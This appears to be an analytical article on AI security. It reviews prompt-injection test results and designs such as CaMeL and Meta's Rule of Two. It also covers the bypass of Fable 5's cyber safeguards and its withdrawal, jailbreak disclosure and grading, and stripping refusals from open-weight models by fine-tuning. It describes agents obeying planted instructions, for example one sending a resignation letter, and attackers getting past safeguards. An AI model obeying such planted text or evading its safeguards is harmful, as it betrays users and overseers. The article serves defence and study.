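Anthropic published results on the new collection in the card for Opus 5 in July 2026 and in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 in September. The table gives the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once within the number of attempts shown.

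| Edition | Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| September | Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| September | Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

In September, the strongest model from another company was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic chose which results to publish. Anthropic left out models that had been targets in the recent competitions, which is fair because attackers had tailored some of the attacks to those models.

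All of these attacks are static, and the measured success rate depends heavily on which ones are in the collection. Between July and September, Gray Swan's collection grew from 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios to 1,804 in 37, and the attack success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. In the September test, a cybersecurity classifier also redirected some requests to the older Opus 4.8, though Anthropic found that this made little difference to the success rates it checked.

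Anthropic tests coding agents with a stronger attacker, Gray Swan's program Shade, which gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The September results below are for models with extended reasoning switched on. The "probes" are detectors that inspect a tool's output before the model acts on it.

| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
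|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 did best against the fixed collection but worst here. Sonnet 5 did best here, although its July attack success rate against the fixed collection, 5.9% after 15 attempts, was the highest of the four Claude models Anthropic compared. A company choosing between them on the fixed benchmark alone could easily pick the wrong one for a coding agent.

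Shade, which Anthropic presents as an adaptive test, is only partly adaptive. Gray Swan trains the program on these 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against newer ones, including Fable 5.1. Further training against Fable 5.1 itself might make the attacks more successful. However, as Anthropic points out, real attackers have disadvantages that Shade does not, because they rarely know the target's exact set-up and they risk detection with every attempt.

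The successes were also unevenly spread, since nine scenarios withstood all 200 attempts on Fable 5.1.

Results from different months don't give a reliable trend, because the attacks change as well as the models. In February, VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. The attack program Shade broke the later Opus 5 in 13 of 40 coding scenarios in July and 27 in September. Opus 5 seems unlikely to have weakened so much in two months, so Gray Swan probably improved Shade or changed the scenarios.

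Reported results improved for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Attackers succeeded against Opus 4.6 on 17.8% of first attempts, and their success rate had risen to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. In July, Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in only one of 14 computer-use scenarios.

Kurakin and colleagues ran a more fully adaptive test of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, in which extra attempts also helped the strongest attacker considerably. Like Anthropic's test, it suggests that recent models can resist most planted instructions but that a persistent attacker still finds some that work.

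### Why the problem may be permanent

In the NCSC article, David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions, mark which text is data, or scan for attacks, but he thinks all of these methods try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology doesn't make. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises limiting the damage they can do.

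Two weeks later, OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says prompt injection, much like scams against people, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". The agent may find planted instructions in emails, calendar invitations, shared documents or any web page, and OpenAI expects attackers to keep adapting.

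OpenAI trained an attack program by reinforcement learning. The program could test a planted instruction on a simulated copy of the agent, read the agent's private reasoning and revise the instruction before finalizing it. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a planted email and sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead. OpenAI used attacks like this to train a more resistant version of the agent, but did not report how often attacks succeeded against either version.

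The two arguments support slightly different conclusions. David C's argument is about how current models work, and it explains why nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore a planted instruction. A model without that guarantee might still fail very rarely, and he writes only that complete prevention may never come. OpenAI's comparison with scams is about attackers, so it would apply even to a model that was much better at identifying who is giving it instructions.

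People also receive instructions and information through the same senses, and some fall for scams. Businesses still let staff open the post, partly because a clerk who believes a fraudulent letter usually can't transfer a large sum without a second signature. *Agent security in the enterprise*, an OpenAI guide from August 2026, takes this approach. It tells companies to treat anything an agent retrieves as untrusted and says that "instructions alone are a weak defense". Companies should ask what the most harmful action is that a deceived agent could complete without approval from a person or another system.

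### Fixing the plan before the agent reads

Parameterised queries are safe because the command is complete before the untrusted text arrives. CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich (2025), applies a similar idea to programs built around a language model. David C describes the CaMeL paper as one of the first major publications on handling prompt injection through design.

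An ordinary agent chooses each action after reading everything its tools have returned so far:

$$a_t = f(q, o_1, \ldots, o_{t-1})$$

Here $q$ is the user's request, $o_1$ to $o_{t-1}$ are the texts returned by the tools, and $a_t$ is the next action. The bakery's newsletter is one of these texts, so it can influence every action that follows. In simplified form, CaMeL chooses the whole sequence from the request alone:

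$$(a_1, \ldots, a_n) = f(q)$$

For Maya, a planning model would receive her request but not her emails. It would write a short program to search the inbox for "picnic", extract the address of Saturday's picnic from the results, and send that address to Sam. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), an independent analysis, explains that these programs are written in a restricted version of Python.

An ordinary program then carries out the steps. For the second step, it gives the emails to another model that can only return text. If the hidden line deceives this model, it may return the wrong address, but it has no tools, so it can't forward anything. The plan contains no step for forwarding the newsletter, and text in the newsletter can't add one.

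The program also checks permissions before each action. It records where every piece of data came from, and anything calculated from several pieces inherits all their sources:

$$\mathrm{src}\big(g(v_1,\ldots,v_k)\big) = \mathrm{src}(v_1)\cup\cdots\cup\mathrm{src}(v_k)$$

Suppose the rule for sending email is that the recipient must come from Maya's request or her address book. Maya named Sam, so the program allows the message. If she had asked the assistant to write to whoever is organising the picnic, the recipient's address would come from an email, and the program would block the message or ask her to approve it. A separate rule can limit what the message contains.

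These checks are more precise than an ordinary sandbox, which restricts the programs and services an agent can reach. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that if the sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send private data out in a plausible message. Microsoft's related system, FIDES, also controls how information moves through an agent, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

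CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack. The newsletter can't change the order of the steps or choose a recipient that the rules forbid, however it is worded. This is a much stronger assurance than a low attack success rate in a test, provided the planner sees only the trusted request and the program enforces the rules correctly.

CaMeL doesn't protect Maya from false information. If someone emails her the wrong address for the picnic, CaMeL may pass it on to Sam, and he will go to the wrong park. The text extracted as the address might also contain a planted instruction for Sam's assistant. The protection depends on the permission rules too, because a rule that lets Maya's contacts receive anything in her inbox would allow many kinds of leak.

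*Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that some features of Python make strong guarantees about information flow difficult, including the way errors can change what a program does next. For example, if a plan stops with an error only when a private email contains a certain word, an outsider who can see that it stopped learns that the email contains that word.

The design also makes the assistant less flexible. The plan can include a branch for a cancelled picnic, but if the choir's email asks everyone to fill in an allergy form, the assistant won't fill it in unless Maya makes a new request. She may also have to approve harmless messages because they match the same rules as dangerous ones.

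### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test that doesn't require a special planner. Within one session, an agent working on its own should have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

For example, to steal data, an attacker has to get an instruction into the agent, reach the private data and send it out, so removing any one of the three properties prevents the theft. If a task needs all three, Meta requires human approval or another reliable check. Meta calls prompt injection an unsolved weakness of all language models and intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse it.

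Maya's assistant has all three properties, as does the "Email-Bot" in Meta's example. Removing A would mean reading only emails from trusted senders, such as close friends. The assistant would then ignore the newsletter, but it also couldn't summarise a message from a new dentist. It could still read the planted instruction if a friend forwarded the newsletter or lost control of her account.

Without B, the assistant would have no access to private data. That can work for an agent doing web research in an isolated browser, but Maya's assistant needs to open her inbox to find information about her picnic.

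Restricting C is the most practical choice for email. The assistant could read everything but send messages only to trusted recipients or after Maya had checked the draft. Maya might read three drafts a day carefully, but with 50 she may start approving them without looking. Meta acknowledges that users can blindly confirm a warning, and that some useful agents run in the background, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective.

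Some agents can stay more useful if their permissions change partway through a task. An agent might first search the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. What it found online could still contain a planted instruction, but the agent could not send the files out. This works only when the task divides neatly into those stages.

Meta says following the rule doesn't prevent spam, mistakes by the agent or false information in its answers. A company that mainly fears a leaked customer database may tolerate these problems, but false information could be the main danger for someone who relies on an agent to summarise medical advice.

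### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

These designs largely prevent unauthorised actions by agents with predictable tasks, but they seem to leave open-ended agents exposed. If an agent only books meeting rooms, its developer can allow only a fixed set of booking steps, so text on a web page can't make it send an email.

However, an agent that is allowed to use a tool may not be allowed to do everything the tool makes possible. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a software subscription is about to expire and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing the subscription commits the company to a contract that nobody authorised. A rule that checked only the supplier and the amount would allow the renewal, and an attacker could exploit this by planting a reminder in text the agent reads.

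Open-ended tasks are harder to protect because the user may want the agent to follow instructions that it finds. A user who asks an agent to install a program according to its manual, or to deal with everything in her inbox, wants it to act on text that she hasn't read. A plan made from her request alone can't contain the necessary steps. Experts cited in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) call the risks "a feature not a bug", which is an accurate description for tasks like these.

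Design can still limit the damage. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, but the code repository contains instructions to install unapproved software and switch off a security test. The agent can read anything in the repository and propose changes, but it can't deploy them, and separate rules block the unapproved software. A deceived agent could waste time or propose a harmful change, but the developer would have a chance to reject it.

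A browser agent that shops, books travel and answers messages has fewer natural limits of this kind, so its safety depends more on how well the model resists attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. This is a striking improvement, since VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.8 without safeguards was much weaker in the browser than in coding.

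The perfect score in the July test is weaker evidence than it appears. Anthropic's September card says that its browser attacks were first generated against the older Opus 4.7 and then reused on newer models, and that they still succeed when the additional safeguards are off. If the July test used the same method, its score shows that the whole product resisted old attacks, but not how well it would resist an attacker who had studied its safeguards. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what attackers might try, zero failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 2.3%.

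A very low failure rate can also produce many victims, because attackers can copy a planted instruction at almost no cost. Anthropic notes that the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. If $n$ assistants read it and each has a probability $p$ of obeying, the expected number of successes is

$$np$$

At Fable 5.1's rate of 0.1% for a single attempt, a million emails would produce 1,000 successful attacks on average. The actual number might be close to zero or far above 1,000, because an email that works against one assistant will probably work against others with the same set-up.

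OpenAI advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, check its requests for confirmation and give it specific tasks, instead of telling it to read their emails and do whatever is necessary. David C suggests a stricter test for developers. If their system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool. An assistant that reads emails from strangers and can empty Maya's bank account without asking her would fail this test, while one that drafts replies for her to send would probably pass.

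## What happens when a bypass is found in a deployed model?

Developers can deal with safeguards that sometimes fail by limiting what a deceived agent can do, or by repairing the safeguards whenever someone bypasses them. The best-documented attempt at repair is that of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic withdrew three days after launch because of a reported bypass and brought back 19 days later.

### Nineteen days offline

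Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the general public, relying on the model's safeguards to keep customers from using the same hacking ability.

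Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past some of those safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a White House call about something else. Officials there encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, and he did the same day. On 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

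That evening Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls that required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government let some US organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and withdrew the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day.

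### What the bypass did

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic argues that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. In its own tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also produce the exploit demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic doesn't report how much help it gave those models, which matters because a known flaw is easier to find than an unknown one.

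Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. According to The Decoder, Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told her followers that it described a technique defenders use, not a jailbreak.

The government's concern is harder to assess. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, unnamed officials made the more serious technical claim that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities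 of Anthropic's more advanced model. If this is true, Anthropic was badly wrong to describe the bypass as narrow, but the officials offered no public evidence.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He attributed such evaluations to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body. Two secondhand accounts describe CAISI's view of Anthropic's safeguards. In *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official told Axios that CAISI and the National Security Agency had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agree that both the old and the new safeguards are extraordinarily strong.

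Accounts also differ on how Anthropic behaved. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, according to Fortune (2026). A source close to the company told Fox Business that it never refused to fix anything and had received no details in the first call. Both may be partly right, since The Decoder reports that Anthropic refused for hours to take the model down, which is different from refusing to repair it. Relations were already poor, and Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. The bypass may therefore have prompted the order without being its only cause.

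Much of the argument is about what a narrow bypass is evidence of. Anthropic judged this one by what it had let Amazon do, which by the company's account was very little. The government had reason to worry about the next one, because the same filters restricted access to the abilities of Mythos. But a narrow bypass is weak evidence of whether a broad one can be found, because experts find narrow ones in every model. Anthropic objected that withdrawing a model over every narrow bypass would halt new releases across the industry. According to press accounts, officials asked for guardrails that nobody could bypass, which is robustness in the strictest sense and more than any developer can deliver.

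The government was also using a law meant for other things. The law firm Mayer Brown points out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the Commerce Department had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

### The repair and the safety margin

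Anthropic repaired Fable 5 by training an improved safety classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through is too vague to help an attacker. It says the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't give a false-positive rate. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user, so someone whose harmless request is flagged usually gets a weaker answer rather than a refusal.

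A user whose request triggers the new classifier may get much the same result from the substitute model, Opus 4.8, unless that model's own safeguards intervene. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 found the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic is right that the bypass was harmless, blocking it protected almost nobody. The repair is easier to justify if the classifier also catches similar requests on which Fable 5 would perform better than other models, but Anthropic has published no figures on that.

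The repair extended something Anthropic calls the safety margin. A classifier gives each request $x$ a score $s(x)$ for how harmful it looks, and blocks it if the score reaches a threshold $\tau$. Suppose a harmful request scores 0.9 and the threshold is 0.7. An attacker who can disguise the request so that its score falls by $d$ gets through when

$$s(x) - d < \tau$$

so here any $d$ above 0.2 will do. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.4, the attacker needs a $d$ above 0.5. The price is that every honest request scoring between 0.4 and 0.7 is now blocked too. Those requests are the margin.

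Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups. It prohibits uses such as writing ransomware. It also blocks high-risk work that professionals do legitimately, such as developing exploits, because the classifier can't distinguish authorized users from unauthorized ones. As a safety margin, it blocks a large share of low-risk work, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. Debugging and other plainly benign work should pass, but some of it falls within the margin too. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin larger than for any earlier launch.

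Under this scheme, a minor jailbreak gets an answer from inside the margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classifies Amazon's finding as minor. That label fits the vulnerabilities better than the exploit demonstration, because Anthropic lists exploit development as a high-risk use. The classification holds only if severity is judged by whether weaker models can do the same.

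A margin can shrink again. Anthropic later adjusted Fable 5's biology classifier so that it blocks far fewer harmless biology questions than at launch.

### Why one patch says little about the next attack

A figure of 99% for one technique is a static result. Suppose an attacker knows three techniques, which succeed 40%, 30% and 5% of the time. An attacker who can choose will use the best, so his success rate is

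$$\max(s_1, s_2, s_3)$$

or 40%. A patch that stops 99% of the first technique cuts its success rate to 0.4%, but the attacker switches to the second and still succeeds 30% of the time. Someone who knew only the first technique is almost completely shut out. Patches therefore work best against people who copy published attacks, and worst against those who invent their own.

Even a filter that is this good at catching harm of every kind produces mostly false alarms, because harmful requests are rare. Imagine that 100 requests in a million are harmful, and that a filter catches 99% of them and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It stops 99 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. The chance that a blocked request was harmful is

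$$\frac{99}{99 + 5{,}000} \approx 1.9\%$$

so a company that banned every user it blocked would ban about 50 innocent people for each guilty one, if each request came from a different person.

The false alarms would also be spread unevenly. If all 5,000 came from 50,000 requests about programming, programmers would have one request in ten blocked, while people asking for recipes would be unaffected. Fable 5's users are in roughly this position, since the new classifier's errors fall on coding and debugging.

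Widening the margin soon blocks many more harmless requests. If the developer had to accept a false-positive rate of 2% to catch the last harmful request, it would block another 15,000 harmless ones. That could be worthwhile if the harmful request might help someone shut down a power grid, but it would make little sense if the answer is in a textbook.

### Patching as a strategy

If attackers will always find another technique, patching can still keep the number of working ones small. A standard result from the study of queues gives the average number $N$ that work at any moment:

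$$N = \lambda T$$

Here $\lambda$ is how many new techniques attackers find per month and $T$ is how many months each one lasts. If they find two a month and each lasts two weeks, about one is usable at any time. If each lasts three and a half months, about seven are usable. Stronger safeguards reduce $\lambda$, as when AISI's experts went from needing minutes to find a technique to needing hours, and faster repairs reduce $T$. $T$ is measured from when an attacker finds the technique, which may be long before the developer hears of it.

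One way to shorten $T$ is to fix a model against a whole family of attacks using only a few samples. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that some methods can already do this. A developer can use a language model to turn one reported attack into many variations, much as Anthropic produced the training data for its first classifiers, and then train a classifier on them. The classifier may then catch attacks that nobody has reported, depending on how closely they resemble the original.

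A developer also has to notice the attack. Anthropic requires customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks, and it admits that this hurts its relations with customers. When it misses an attack, it depends on whoever finds the attack to report it.

### Why finders may keep quiet

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper has tried to report jailbreaks himself, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. Both companies run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but a researcher must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from discussing even repaired jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's consent. A researcher who finds that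 one method works on several companies' models may not be free to warn the others.

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google argues that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, so a reporting programme is the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, citing repairs made using only a few example attacks. Google has a point about the underlying weakness, but it can still be worth blocking a particular technique right away.

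A published jailbreak can do harm before the developer fixes it, which justifies some secrecy. But companies also have bad reasons to stay silent, because a written record of a reported danger could help someone who later sues them, and admitting to a universal jailbreak is embarrassing. The companies grade the reports themselves, usually by criteria that outsiders can't see.

The Fable 5 affair may discourage companies from sharing their own findings, because a routine test by an investor ended in a worldwide shutdown. Yet Anthropic afterwards opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 that anyone may join without a non-disclosure agreement. Participants are not paid, but they can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic and can report the same jailbreak to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, since Anthropic's programme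 for weapons jailbreaks remains closed.

They propose an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, alert every affected company and set a deadline after which the finder may publish. They base it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done this for ordinary software flaws since 1988. The comparison is weaker for publication, because publishing a software flaw is fairly safe once vendors have issued a repair, but a jailbreak may keep working on models whose developers never fix it or no longer control them. A clearinghouse would probably have to keep some methods secret indefinitely. Publishing only that they exist, which companies they affected and how long repairs took would still tell the public much more than it learns now.

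### Grading a jailbreak

Nobody had an agreed way to rate how serious Amazon's finding was. Anthropic published a draft scale in July. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework for cyber jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the framework's four scores, each from 0 to 3.

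| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools and models | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

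The scores add up to a rating from low to critical, but the capability gain score limits how far the other scores can raise or lower that rating. Companies should handle a jailbreak under their ordinary policies if it scores zero for capability gain. Anthropic's July scale works similarly.

The framework would have narrowed the dispute over Fable 5 to something testers can check, though it would not have ended it. The capability gain was zero by Anthropic's account and three by that of the officials who spoke of full cyber abilities. A neutral laboratory could have given the same code and equal help to Fable 5 with the bypass and to several weaker models, and compared the results within days.

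The choice of laboratory matters because a company that grades jailbreaks of its own models has a motive to find no gain. Barton-Cooper and Gleave raised this problem in August, when they welcomed Anthropic's scale, and asked for independent experts to hear appeals. A common scale makes biased grading easier to spot but doesn't prevent it.

The moving baseline is also a weakness. If a company releases a poorly protected model that can do everything Fable 5 can, the capability gain from jailbreaking Fable 5 falls to zero, even though the public is in more danger. The lower score is sensible for deciding which repair to do first, since fixing Fable 5 would no longer help much. But a year of falling scores would not show that the world had become safer.

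Adding the scores can also give very different jailbreaks the same total. A jailbreak with 3 for gain, 3 for scope and 0 for the rest totals 6, as does one with 1, 1, 2 and 2. The first could be disastrous in the hands of a few experts, while the second could be a minor convenience for thousands of novices. The special role of capability gain may distinguish them, but the total alone does not. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December, and Kumari reports that it will test the framework on different jailbreaks. Meanwhile, the Forum advises against relying on the ratings.

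### Where patching stops

Anthropic could repair Fable 5 for every user at once because Anthropic or its partners control the computers that run the model. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall or repair copies that people have downloaded.

Someone who has a copy of the model doesn't need a jailbreak, because they can remove its refusals by fine-tuning it (training it further) on examples of compliance. This costs far less than building a model, since the knowledge is already there and only the refusals have to change. The developer therefore has to prevent misuse before release, for instance by leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

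Attackers can also leave a well-defended model for a weaker one that a company hosts. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* concludes that the security of the whole ecosystem depends greatly on the weakest frontier models within reach. If $a_j$ is what model $j$ can do once its safeguards are gone, and $c_j$ is the cost of getting past them, then the cost of help with a task that needs ability $g$ is

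$$c(g) = \min_{j\,:\,a_j \ge g} c_j$$

An attacker will pick the cheapest model that can do the task. FAR.AI estimates that getting past the defences costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and over $14,000 for Fable 5. If both models can do the task, the attacker needs to spend only about $58, and doubling Fable 5's defences wouldn't raise that. If an open-weight model can do it, the attacker pays only for some fine-tuning.

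If only Fable 5 can do a task, its safeguards alone determine how hard it is to get that task done. One developer's strong safeguards are therefore most useful for the abilities in which its model leads, and for as long as it leads. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's defence of Fable 5. If weaker models could produce everything in Amazon's report, the bypass did little damage, but the safeguard it defeated had also provided little protection.

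Prompt injection is different, because the attacker can't choose which assistant the victim uses. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan's tracker of AI hazards, launched in December 2026, found that within 15 attempts, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Someone who switches from Nemotron to Gemini is much safer immediately, even if other people keep using weak models.
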